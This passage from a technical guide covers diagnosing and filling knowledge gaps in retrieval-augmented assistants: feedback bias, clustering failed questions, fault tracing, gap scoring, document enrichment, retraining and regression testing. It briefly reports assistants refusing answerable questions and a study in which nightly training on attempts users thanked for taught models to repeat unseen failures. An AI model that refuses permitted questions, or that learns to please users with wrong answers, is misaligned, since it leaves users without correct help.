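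Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to remove the bias by grouping conversations by topic and estimating how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. They simulated ratings for a public dataset and treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 points. Their best correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed prior estimates of the click rates. Without these estimates, the corrected figures were still wrong by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and click rates fit the same ratings equally well.

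Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get these prior estimates from the feedback, by counting how often a thumbs-up arrives and how far thumbs-down ratings outnumber thumbs-up ratings. The difficulty is visible in the shop's first row, where the two ratings are almost equally common although dissatisfied customers are ten times as likely to click. The paper also cites a real system with 34% positive ratings and a "true" quality of 83%, but the 83% is itself an estimate from an earlier publication of the same method.

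Even a perfect correction would measure satisfaction, not correctness, since Morandi and Viswanathan define a good answer as one that a person would rate satisfactory. Users often can't tell whether an answer is correct. One participant in the Oxford medical trial, for example, trusted the AI because it seemed confident. A customer may give a thumbs-down to the correct answer that worn shoes can't be returned. Another may give a thumbs-up to the old 30-day rule and learn that it was wrong only when the shop refuses the return.

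## Finding missing content and adding it

Only some bad answers call for a new document. To identify them, the operator collects failed questions, groups them by subject and checks whether the knowledge base already contains the answers. The operator then ranks the missing subjects, adds documents and tests again.

### Collecting failed questions

The obvious places to look for missing content are questions the system declined to answer, thumbs-down ratings, answers that graders marked wrong, and chats in which the customer asked for a person. Detectors for unanswerable questions can find more cases. But many declined questions don't need a new document, as the unnecessary refusals in the canary test showed.

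Missing content doesn't always lead to a refusal. Gemini RAG answered nearly every canary that Do Rosario and colleagues gave it, so its refusals would have revealed almost none of those gaps. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company chatbot what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the language model gives the right answer from memory. The same fault could lead to a wrong answer about the company's own procedures, which the model never saw in training. The operator should also take a random sample of answers that seemed fine and check whether the retrieved text supports them.

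### Grouping questions by subject

Failed questions soon become too numerous to read one by one, and many are requests for the same thing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations from its Claude.ai assistant. A language model summarises the subject of each conversation, and an embedding model converts the summary into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating these two steps. Another language model reads samples from each group and writes a title. The system then arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings, and an analyst can colour the groups by the share of requests that Claude refused.

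For a shop, grouping summaries should work better than grouping raw questions, because "How do I return an item?" and "shoes dont fit what now" would probably get similar summaries. It is also cheap, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known subjects, it put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. An operator deciding which document to write needs finer distinctions, such as between returns of worn shoes and returns of customised ones, and the test didn't measure whether Clio can make them.

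Clio was built to study usage and catch misuse, so a group with many refusals may contain requests that Claude refused for safety reasons. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. If only three business customers of the shop asked about customs forms, Clio would discard their question. Lowering the minimum size would keep it, but the group's title might then identify the companies. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of summary, so larger groups may carry some risk too.

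An operator can also group failed questions by the missing fact. The sufficiency judge in Li and colleagues' *S2G-RAG* lists one to three missing items for each question and names the person or thing each item concerns. Its prompt tells it to ignore what it already knows and judge only the retrieved text. If the question and the documents use different names for the same thing, the judge has to list one item instead of two. Forty differently worded questions might then all have "battery price" as the missing item, and one line in a price list could answer them.

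### Finding the stage that failed

For each group, the operator needs to know whether the answer is missing or the system failed to use it. Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog to find the faulty stage from a system's logs, without needing a correct answer to compare against. The logs record each request to an outside service, such as a language model or a document database. RAGLog assigns each request to one of five stages: rewriting the question, embedding it, retrieving chunks, reranking them and writing the answer.

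It then runs three kinds of check on each stage. Simple rules detect problems such as a name or date that was lost when the system rewrote the question. An embedding model measures how similar the question is to the retrieved chunks. A small language model lists the facts needed for an answer and looks for each one in the chunks. If a fact is in none of the retrieved chunks, the retriever probably caused the error. If it is only in chunks that the reranker dropped, the reranker probably did. If the model that writes the answer received the fact but left it out, the error is in the writing stage. A set of trained classifiers combines all the measurements into a diagnosis for each stage.

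Naveed and colleagues tested RAGLog on 1,500 answers from five open-source RAG systems and compared it with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that received the same logs. RAGLog and Claude Code used Claude Haiku 5.5, while Codex used GPT-5.5.

| | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty stages found | 78% | 46% | 40% |
| Flags that were correct | 68% | 80% | 76% |
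| Wrong answers traced to the earliest faulty stage | 78% | 59% | 55% |
| Correct answers with a hidden fault, fault found | 71% | 29% | 16% |
| Cost per question | $0.005 | $0.011 | $0.037 |

The third row matters most here because it shows how often a tool would send the operator to the right place after a failure. It covers the 349 of 357 wrong answers that had at least one faulty stage. RAGLog is less suitable for searching all traffic, since it also flagged 13.6% of the runs without any fault. These figures depend on labels from language models. Two models labelled every stage using reference answers, a third settled disagreements, and nobody checked the test labels by hand. The researchers haven't yet tested RAGLog in a production system.

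RAGLog can rule out a content gap when the needed passage was retrieved. In one example from Naveed and colleagues, a chatbot tells an employee that the documents don't mention parental leave. The logs show that the language model received the right passage but didn't use it, so writing another leave policy wouldn't help.

A retriever fault is harder to interpret because RAGLog flags the retriever when the retrieved chunks don't contain the answer, whether the retriever missed a document or the document never existed. Separating the two cases mattered little in the test. For the two collections of web searches, for example, the researchers built knowledge bases that contained the documents the questions referred to.

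### Checking whether the document exists

For a few questions from each group, the operator can search by hand with the words an expert would use and ask the people who maintain the documents. In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) automated a similar search at JPMorgan Chase. Their method lists the topics that the first answer and its documents cover, then has a language model write five questions about topics that may be missing. The system's own retriever fetches up to 50 documents for each question, and another model keeps those that add something new. The method repeats this up to three times.

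If the search finds the missing answer, the operator has a retrieval problem and doesn't need a new document. Joshi and colleagues audited 400 questions in two live systems with private documents. People judged 180 of the documents found in live traffic, and 73.9% added information. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the content is missing, because it depends on the same retriever that failed before. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, the method found only 90.1% of the needed documents, even though all of them were present.

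Suppose the retriever returned nothing useful for 100 of the shop's questions, and the documents really are missing for 60 of them. If the search finds 90% of the existing documents, it will wrongly report 4 of the other 40 as missing. If it finds only half, it will wrongly report 20, which is a quarter of the 80 it reports as missing. The lower rate may be more realistic for an operator, since the 90.1% appears to include documents that the first search had already found.

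Even a deeper search can miss relevant documents. On a collection of COVID-19 research, 21.2% of the relevant documents the method found did not appear in the top 500 results of any of the three ordinary searches. The method needs 250 to 500 model calls per question, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it for periodic samples. An operator could save money by auditing a few questions from each group and applying the result to the whole group.

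### Scoring a gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to rank the subjects missing from the knowledge base of mindline.sg, Singapore's national digital mental health service. The knowledge base had 387 documents. To measure what people needed, they collected 1,223 public posts from a forum where users ask professional counsellors questions. They used 978 posts to find gaps and kept the rest for testing.

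They started with 46 concerns that counsellors use to classify clients' problems and divided each into eight, giving 368 subtopics. GPT-4o then assigned one subtopic to every post and every document. For a subtopic with *f* posts and *d* documents, the gap score is

gap = log(1 + f) / log(1 + fmax) × [log((D + 1) / (d + 1))]^1.5

Here *D* is the number of documents in the knowledge base and *fmax* is the number of posts about the most popular subtopic. The first factor rises with demand, and the second rises as documents become scarcer. With D = 387 and an invented fmax of 100, natural logarithms give these scores:

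| Questions | Documents | Gap score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 9.55 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.65 |
| 60 | 40 | 3.00 |

The logarithm reduces differences in demand. Sixty questions count only 2.3 times as much as five, so a subject that few people raise can outrank a popular one that has plenty of documents. Chan and colleagues scored gaps on a scale up to 100. The largest gap, self-critical thoughts and low self-worth, had no documents and about 59 posts, as estimated from the scores. It accounted for 6% of the posts, but its score-based share of the new articles was only about 2%. About 60 subtopics with one post each and no documents had a combined share of about a fifth.

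Some of these gaps may be labelling errors. "Breakups, separation, and emotional recovery" appears twice in the ranking under the same main topic, once with documents and once without. The largest gap may also be smaller than it looks, because each document had only one label. An article about the "inner critic" could count towards self-esteem but not towards self-critical thoughts, which the list puts under depression. Even if the 387 documents had been spread evenly across the 368 subtopics, each subtopic would have had only about one.

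Counting documents also doesn't show whether they help. Chan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rate how well each document suited posts on the same subtopic, with up to 50 points for relevance and 50 for practical help. They averaged the ratings of the three best documents for each post and turned that average into a second gap score, which was high when the documents were poor. The final ranking gave both scores equal weight, or used only the first score if there were no documents. Changing the weights altered at most 24.2% of the articles chosen.

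Neither score includes the harm done by a bad answer. Suppose the 60 questions in the first row are about leasing a bicycle, and the two documents answer 20 of them. The five in the second row are about a swollen battery, which can catch fire. If one failed battery question does as much harm as 50 failed leasing questions, the weighted battery failures total 250 and the leasing failures 40, so the battery guide should come first. The operator has to judge what the weight should be, but leaving harm out of the ranking amounts to giving every failure a weight of 1.

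### How much new content the service needed

Chan and colleagues then tested whether the ranking saved work. They collected 7,640 more articles from seven health and psychology websites and added them to the original 387 to form a reference collection. They also built ten smaller targeted collections, dividing the new articles among subtopics according to the gap scores, and ten random collections of matching sizes.

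They tested each collection with four pipelines. The baseline returned the three documents most similar to a post. The reranking pipeline fetched 20 candidates and used GPT-4o-mini to choose the best three. The hierarchical pipeline did the same but searched sections instead of whole documents, and the query transformation pipeline rewrote the post before searching and reranking. GPT-4o-mini graded the three documents that each pipeline returned for each test post. The table gives the growth needed to reach about 95% of the reference collection's grade, with the number of added articles in brackets.

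| Pipeline | Targeted articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 318% (1,230) | 763% (2,954) |
| Hierarchical | 74% (288) | 403% (1,560) |
| Reranking | 74% (288) | 318% (1,230) |
| Query transformation | 42% (162) | 232% (898) |

If an expert needed a day for each article, 162 articles would take about nine months and 898 would take four years. The 95% target is less demanding than it sounds, because the original 387 documents already reached 81% to 83% of the reference grade. Getting to 95% meant closing 70% to 74% of the remaining gap. The figure of 898 could be wrong. With query transformation, the random collections with 898 and 1,230 added articles have exactly the same published grade, 78.17, just above the target of 78.11, so one of the two grades may be a copying error.

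A larger problem is that the targeted collections had two advantages over the random ones. They contained more articles on the subtopics with the largest gaps, and within each subtopic they contained the articles that GPT-4o-mini had rated highest. The random collections could therefore have done worse because their articles were worse, and the experiment doesn't show how much the gap scores contributed. A fairer comparison would have kept the number of articles per subtopic but chosen them at random, or taken the highest-rated articles regardless of subtopic.

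The choice of judge adds to the doubt. GPT-4o-mini wrote 7,424 of the 7,640 added articles, chose the articles for the targeted collections, reranked the results in three of the four pipelines and awarded the final grades, using the same rubric each time. If it is biased toward a certain style, articles in that style would have had an advantage at every step. With 162 added articles, the targeted collection led the random one by 2 points in the baseline, which had no GPT-4o-mini reranking, and by 5 to 10 points in the other pipelines. This pattern is consistent with bias, but reranking could also have increased the lead by making better use of good articles.

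Therapists had reviewed the rubric, but no person graded the documents the pipelines returned. The researchers didn't grade any answers written from those documents. Filling known gaps plausibly works better than adding articles at random, but the published savings of 58% to 82% probably overstate the benefit of the gap scores alone.

### Writing, licensing and testing again

Generating an article took GPT-4o-mini 16 seconds and cost $0.0007, so the whole set cost about $5. Chan and colleagues used these articles only as a proof of concept and want qualified professionals to write the real ones. Generated text is even less useful for a private knowledge base. A language model without access to the shop's price for a battery can't put it in a document, and an invented price would become a source for later answers.

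Buying or borrowing text has limits. Of the seven websites, the researchers could keep full articles only from the UK's National Health Service, which publishes them under an open licence. From the others they took titles, headings and word counts. Some gaps can't be filled from any source. Chan and colleagues report that a Swedish government agency listed more than 2,000 questions in mental health for which no systematic review existed or the evidence was inconclusive. For such questions, a document that explains what is uncertain at least lets the system give a better answer than a guess.

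After adding a document, the operator should test the system with questions that nobody used to write the document, and run the old version again for comparison. The test should also include questions the system used to answer correctly, because the new document might interfere with them. For instance, a new leasing guide might outrank the payment terms when a customer asks how to pay for a bicycle. If one of the operator's canaries (questions the system should decline) was about leasing, the system should now answer it, and the operator needs a new canary to replace it.

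### Needs that never reach the logs

Rankings of missing content based on logs count only the questions people asked. A customer whose first question about leasing fails may ring the shop next time or buy elsewhere. Other people never try the assistant, perhaps because they expect it not to understand them. The logs also record a success when someone accepts a wrong answer.

Suppose 200 customers a month need help with returns and another 200 need help with leasing. The assistant handles returns well, so 80% of the customers with returns questions ask it. It has failed on leasing for a year, so only 10% of the customers with leasing questions still try. The logs show 160 questions about returns and 20 about leasing, although the need is the same. The logarithm in the gap score reduces this eightfold difference to a factor of 1.7, which is a reason to use it. But the score is still zero for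 a subject that nobody asks about, no matter how few documents cover it.

Filling such a gap may also bring back customers who had stopped asking about leasing. Leasing questions would then increase, and a monitor might report a distribution shift that the operator caused by improving the system.

An operator has to look outside the system's own logs to find needs that the logs don't record. Chan and colleagues used forum posts and also suggest helpline conversations and surveys. They cite earlier work that used Wikipedia page views to find gaps in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A shop could read its emails and notes from phone calls, since some of the people who gave up on the assistant will email or call instead.

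Every outside source also leaves people out. The forum in Singapore mainly attracts young people, who write about studies, identity and relationships, while mindline.sg also serves adults with worries about parenting, money or grief. Giving older users' posts more weight would partly correct the imbalance, but only for problems that at least one of them had posted about. People who don't go online are missing from both the forum and the service's logs. In a survey of psychiatric patients that Chan and colleagues cite, 29.1% had not used the internet for mental health purposes.

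Surveys can reach those people if the operator recruits respondents outside the assistant. Asking what they last needed help with and where they looked for it is probably more useful than asking which subjects the assistant should cover, since someone who has never used it has little basis for an answer. A survey can also show how many people have a need but never asked the assistant about it, so its estimate of *f* doesn't depend on how well the assistant worked in the past.

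## Improving answers where the content already exists

When a manual search finds the answer in the knowledge base, the operator has to change how the system finds or uses that answer. In pipeline order, the operator can change the question, the documents, the retriever or the language model. Changes to the question or the documents are easier to undo because they don't alter the models.

### Rewriting the question

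A language model can rewrite the customer's message as a clearer search query. For example, it might turn "shoes dont fit what now" into "How do I return shoes that don't fit?" This requires no change to the knowledge base, but it adds a model call before each search. *FLAIR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay for a model such as GPT-4o at seconds to tens of seconds.

FLAIR is the retrieval method behind an assistant for Microsoft's engineers. It can search with both the original and the rewritten question, so a bad rewrite doesn't remove what the original would have found. It then merges several ranked lists by giving each chunk the score

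score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over all lists

Suppose the shop's size guide ranks 1st for the original message and 30th for the rewritten one, while the returns policy ranks 5th and 1st. The guide scores 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 and the policy scores 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318, so the policy ranks higher.

Rewriting a clear question doesn't help when the embedding model represents the passage badly. An extra step can also worsen results for questions that worked before, as the tests of HyDE and reranking showed.

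### Adding explanations to documents

*With Argus Eyes* introduced ARGUS in February 2026, a method that changes the documents instead. It predicts which names a retriever will tend to miss and adds text that explains them.

To measure how often a retriever misses a name, the researchers sampled seven million Wikidata entries and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. For an entry such as a church, they used the opening paragraph about each related entry, such as Romanesque architecture, as a search. The retriever had to find the church's own paragraph among 800 candidates, and the other candidates had no direct link to the search. The church's retrieval probability score is the share of these searches that ranked its paragraph in the top 50. Random ranking would give 0.06, and Contriever averaged only about 0.11. This is a harsh test, since the searches were whole paragraphs and someone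 who asks about Romanesque architecture may not want to hear about one particular church.

The researchers then trained a small model for each retriever to predict this score from the embedding of the name in its paragraph. The predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the retriever. An operator can therefore use such a model to check new documents without running thousands of searches.

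ARGUS finds the names in each document, predicts their scores and flags those below 0.3. BM25 fetches two Wikipedia opening paragraphs for each flagged name. In one version, ARGUS makes a copy of the document for each paragraph and appends the paragraph to it. In the other, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes a single copy with short explanations in brackets after the names. ARGUS adds the copies to the index alongside the original.

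The table shows nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. BRIGHT and ImpliRet are difficult collections in which the question and the right document often share few words.

| Retriever | Test | Original documents | Paragraphs appended | Copy by language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BRIGHT | 9.8 | 14.9 | 11.8 |
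| Contriever | ImpliRet | 16.8 | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| ReasonIR-8B | BRIGHT | 15.0 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| ReasonIR-8B | ImpliRet | 19.1 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| Jina v3 | ImpliRet | 17.9 | 20.8 | 16.4 |

Across eight retrievers, three collections and two cut-offs (the top 5 and the top 10), appending paragraphs added between 1.7 and 6.8 points on average, depending on the collection. The language model's copies added between 1.8 and 2.4 points, but lowered scores in a few cases, such as Jina v3 on ImpliRet.

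By the researchers' own counts, the additions they describe as sparse would be large for some retrievers. With BGE-M3, ARGUS flagged 0.96 names per document on BRIGHT and 2.41 on ImpliRet. At two added copies per name, the index would nearly triple on BRIGHT and grow almost sixfold on ImpliRet. An operator can avoid this growth by replacing each document with the language model's copy. On three of BRIGHT's subjects, replacement raised BGE-M3's score from 10.4 to 13.5, almost as much as keeping both versions did.

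The benefit comes from explaining the names, because adding random Wikipedia text raised the same score only to 10.9. It's less clear that the prediction step matters. Explaining only the flagged names gave 13.9, while explaining every name gave 12.6 in one of the paper's tables and 13.3 in another. For BGE-M3, the prediction step flagged 95% of BRIGHT's names, so the two indexes should have been nearly identical. A small operator could probably skip the prediction and explain every name.

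Wikipedia also doesn't cover a shop's product codes, so the operator would have to supply a glossary. The researchers measured only retrieval, so it's unknown how many more answers would have been right.

Another way to enrich documents is to attach questions they can answer. FLAIR has a language model write five for each chunk, and compares the user's question with these as well as with the chunk. In a simulation where a language model also wrote the test questions, the share of questions with the right document in the top three rose from about 0.40 to 0.60. On 23 real questions about a Microsoft database service, however, the share of correct documents in the top three fell from 0.62 to 0.50, and on 103 questions about another product it barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.57. The real questions favoured the old method, because Zhang and colleagues chose ones the assistant had already answered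 well and counted the documents it had cited as correct. Even so, the generated questions probably helped in the simulation partly because they resembled the test questions.

### Retraining the retriever

Each training example for a retriever contains a question, a passage that answers it, and several that don't. Training adjusts the embedding model to score the correct passage higher than the others. The most useful wrong passages are hard negatives, which look relevant but lack the answer. Since real questions already matched to the passages that answer them are scarce, developers usually have a language model write questions from the documents.

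Dua and colleagues tried this in 2022 by adapting DPR, a retriever trained on questions about Wikipedia, to seven other collections. Two of their methods needed no labelled examples from the new collection. One used a question generator trained on Wikipedia, and the other blanked out a name in a sentence to make a fill-in question. For a third, they gave the language model PaLM eight labelled examples and had it write roughly 8,000 short statements from the new documents. The scores are the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top 100 passages.

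| Collection | Before | Generated questions | Blanked sentences | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar-S (programming) | 50.3% | 68.2% | 66.8% | 71.9% |
| NewsQA (news) | 12.5% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 22.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 50.4% | 45.4% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| SearchQA (trivia) | 63.0% | 54.7% | 52.9% | 63.3% |

Eight labelled examples were enough to prevent the losses that the other methods caused on biomedicine and trivia.

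Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) later compared generated questions with human ones directly in *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*. They trained Contriever on 80,000 MS MARCO documents, using either the questions people had typed or one question per document from GPT-4o-mini. On new MS MARCO-style questions, the retriever trained on human questions did better, with an nDCG@10 of 57.5 against 52.9. On 14 other collections, the one trained on generated questions did slightly better, at 41.4 against 40.4.

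In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared training on generated questions with training on human searches, using the same 10,000 source documents. Generated questions scored higher on BEIR, by 42.9 to 42.2. BEIR is the same kind of mixed test on which Feng and colleagues also found generated questions ahead. Generated questions therefore seem to suit a retriever that will handle many kinds of question, while an operator who knows how the users write should train on the users' own questions if enough exist.

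How well a retriever performs depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that writes its training questions. Lyu and colleagues start with about five questions, each paired with a relevant document. A language model infers from these pairs what users want, writes trial questions, criticises them and revises its instructions. For a collection of financial questions, the first trial questions summarised the documents instead of asking what an investor might ask. On that collection and a medical one, retrievers trained on questions written with the first instructions did worse than one trained only on MS MARCO, while those trained on questions written with the revised instructions did better.

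The method took at most about ten minutes of human work per task, and most runs took 2 to 11 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Its gains were often small for retrievers that were already strong. Qwen3-Embedding-8B improved by 1.1% to 4.6% on three tasks that had no existing training questions, and BGE-M3 by 0.7%, 27.6% and 1.5%. For some tasks, the example pairs came from the same part of the collection as the test questions, which may have helped a little.

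Generating more questions brings diminishing returns. *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) generated up to 800,000 questions for a single collection. But when Feng and colleagues cut their documents from 80,000 to 8,000, with two questions each, Contriever's average on the 14 other collections fell only from 40.9 to 40.7. A small number of real pairs can also help. In *Align Then Adapt* (2026), a light adapter on top of an existing retriever improved results even when trained on only 5% of the labelled pairs.

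After retraining an embedding model, the operator has to re-embed every chunk, since old and new embeddings aren't comparable. The operator also has to recalibrate any similarity threshold, such as the one for declining questions.

### Retraining the language model

A better retriever doesn't fix cases where the language model receives the right passage and still answers wrongly. BM25 found passages containing the answer string for 83% of the programming questions, but the T5 reader's answers had an F1 of only about 10. Some of those passages contained the string only by coincidence, but the reader also gave wrong answers when the passage was relevant.

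Dua and colleagues proposed a test that uses 100 labelled questions to predict which training data would help. The first step converts the retriever's scores for a question into shares that add up to 1. The inputs count as familiar if these shares are closer to a perfect result, with the whole share on the right passage, than to an even spread over all passages. The second step makes a similar measurement using the reader's probabilities for possible answers and compares it with the same measurement on Wikipedia questions. Unfamiliar inputs alone count as covariate shift, unfamiliar answers alone as concept shift, and both together as full shift.

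The gains below are in F1 points and come from retraining the reader, with BM25 as the retriever throughout. For each collection, the gain is calculated from the published scores, taking the better of the two methods that use no labelled examples.

| Shift | Collections | No labelled examples | Eight labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SearchQA | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Concept | BioASQ, Quasar-T | 7.0 | 8.1 |
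| Covariate | Quasar-S | 11.5 | 24.0 |
| Full | CliCR, NewsQA | 3.5 | 9.0 |

Dua and colleagues concluded that full shift requires labelled examples, while generated data alone improves answers under concept and covariate shift. The table supports the claim about full shift, although the paper reports a gain of 12.1 points and the scores in it give a gain of about 9. But using the eight labelled examples also gave better results than generated data alone under concept and covariate shift, so there was little reason to leave them out. The test covered only six collections in four categories, so it is stronger evidence that shifts differ than it is for which repair to choose.

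The readers in this experiment had 770 million parameters. PaLM, with 540 billion, answered the trivia questions from memory with an F1 of 61.5, compared with 37.6 for the retrained reader. On news questions, PaLM scored 8.7 and the reader 23.3. An operator today would more likely start with a large general-purpose model and change its prompt before training it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, training the language model also can't help when the search fails to find the document.

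### Learning from users after release

Ratings and corrections offer training material that nobody has to write. FLAIR uses them without retraining anything. When a user rates an answer, it stores the question, each document the answer relied on and a signal s between −1 and +1. For a new question, it looks up the stored questions that are similar enough and calculates for each document

vote = average of (similarity × s)

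FLAIR removes documents with a negative vote and ranks those with a positive vote higher. If the payment terms had been helpful for one similar question (similarity 0.8) and misleading for another (similarity 0.9), their vote would be (0.8 − 0.9)/2 = −0.05, and FLAIR would remove them.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of 30 questions, 20 of which repeated earlier ones. A language model had written each question from a known document. The simulated user gave five stars if the search found that document and one star if it didn't. The figures are the share of questions for which the right document was in the top three results.

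| Method | Repeated questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Ratings | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Generated questions attached to chunks | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The ratings greatly improved results for repeated questions but did not improve the top three results for new ones. They brought more correct documents into the full list for new questions, but below tenth place, where a language model may never receive them. A shop with a few very common questions could still benefit. Real ratings would be less accurate than the simulated ones. They would also be scarcer, since only 2.4% of interactions with one Microsoft assistant and 4.4% with another had any feedback.

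Corrections can carry over to new questions if they state a rule. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned corrections to 299 questions into 24 small programs for deriving values from the tables. On 1,201 other questions, F1 rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Unlike a rating of one document, each program applies to every question that needs the value it calculates. However, the corrections were simulated from the answer key, and real experts would make mistakes.

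A system also has to use the corrections it stores. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026), a system found the relevant correction for 95% of 80 reworded questions but used it in only 61% of its answers.

Most users don't say whether an answer was right. Of 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, about 82% expressed no opinion and 17% were negative, according to *WildReward* (2026). Explicit ratings can be much more positive. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) reports 2,433 ratings from 30,200 questions to a research assistant, and 85% of the ratings were positive. Complaints are also an imperfect guide to fixing an answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a strong model that used the complaint to revise an answer beat its own fresh attempt in only 44% of comparisons on WildChat, even when the grading took the complaint into account.

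Users' politeness is more dangerous when the system trains on it automatically. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small Qwen3 models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. The tasks were online shopping and customer service rather than question answering. In the customer service test, the users couldn't see whether the system had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures they had thanked it for. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures in the training material tended to end with worse performance (rank correlation −0.81). Similarly, a customer who thanks the shop's assistant for quoting the old 30-day return rule would teach it to keep giving that answer.

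### Keeping what already worked

Training on a new group's questions can make a model worse for the old group, because both depend on the same internal numbers. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients, the directions in which those numbers would have to move to increase the errors on each group fastest. A small training step on new questions moves against g_new and changes the error on old questions by about

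−step × (g_old · g_new)

If the two directions conflict, the product is negative and the old group's error rises. Now suppose a share m of the training questions comes from the old group. The change becomes

−step × [m × |g_old|² + (1 − m) × (g_old · g_new)]

The gradient term from old questions always lowers the error on those questions. If g_old and g_new are the gradients on old and new questions, and g_old · g_new is −0.25 × |g_old|², then making 20% of the training questions old ones is just enough to cancel the harm from the new ones. The gradient directions change during training, so an operator has to try several shares to find a good one.

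Mixing new questions with the original training data doesn't always prevent retrieval from getting worse. Dua and colleagues kept the original Wikipedia questions in the training data, but retrieval on trivia still fell by 8 to 10 points after they added questions generated without labelled examples. When Feng and colleagues trained Contriever on twenty varied questions per document instead of one, nDCG@10 rose from 50.7 to 64.4 on questions about novels but fell from 68.3 to 58.0 on a set of Wikipedia questions. The average over four collections rose only from 52.3 to 52.5.

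Other remedies limit how far the model can change. Kongsilp lists two: penalties for altering weights that mattered to earlier tasks, and adapters, which add a small trainable part to a fixed model. Models trained with adapters tend to learn less but also forget less. Kongsilp's nightly training used an adapter and replayed each model's 150 most recent training examples, so older examples gradually dropped out of the replay. An operator who wants to protect an old group should draw the replayed questions from the whole history instead.

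In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), training on 14,000 logged interactions improved results on every benchmark tested, so a loss in performance isn't inevitable. But these were general benchmarks, which might not detect a decline for a small group of users.

### Checking a repair

The test needs questions that played no part in the repair, as it does after adding a document, and here they should come from the affected group. If the shop retrained its retriever for business customers, it should test with real messages from business customers who have no messages in the training data, since one person often reuses the same template. If the logs contain too few of these messages, people from that group can write questions about what they need, without looking at the documents first. The model that wrote the training questions shouldn't write the test, because the same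 patterns would appear in both. FLAIR's attached questions did well on generated tests and poorly on real ones, which may reflect this problem, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

Running the old and new versions on the same questions makes a small test more informative. Let f be the number of wrong answers the repair fixed and b the number of right answers it broke. Then

z = (f − b) / √(f + b)

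and a value above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 questions, 24 fixed and 12 broken, accuracy rises by 4 points and z is 2.0. Reading the 12 broken answers may show what the repair disturbed.

The operator also needs the result for each group, because the same fix can raise overall accuracy on one mix of questions and lower it on another. Suppose retraining raises the shop's accuracy on repair questions from 40% to 60% but lowers it on order questions from 95% to 88%. With the deployment shares, overall accuracy rises by 0.35 × 20 − 0.40 × 7 = 4.2 points. With the old tuning shares, it falls by 0.70 × 7 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.9 points.

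Finally, the operator should rerun all the old tests, including the canaries. A retriever that returns more plausible passages may lead the language model to answer questions it used to decline. If results for the old group have fallen, the operator can add more of that group's questions to the training data or use the retrained model only for the new group.
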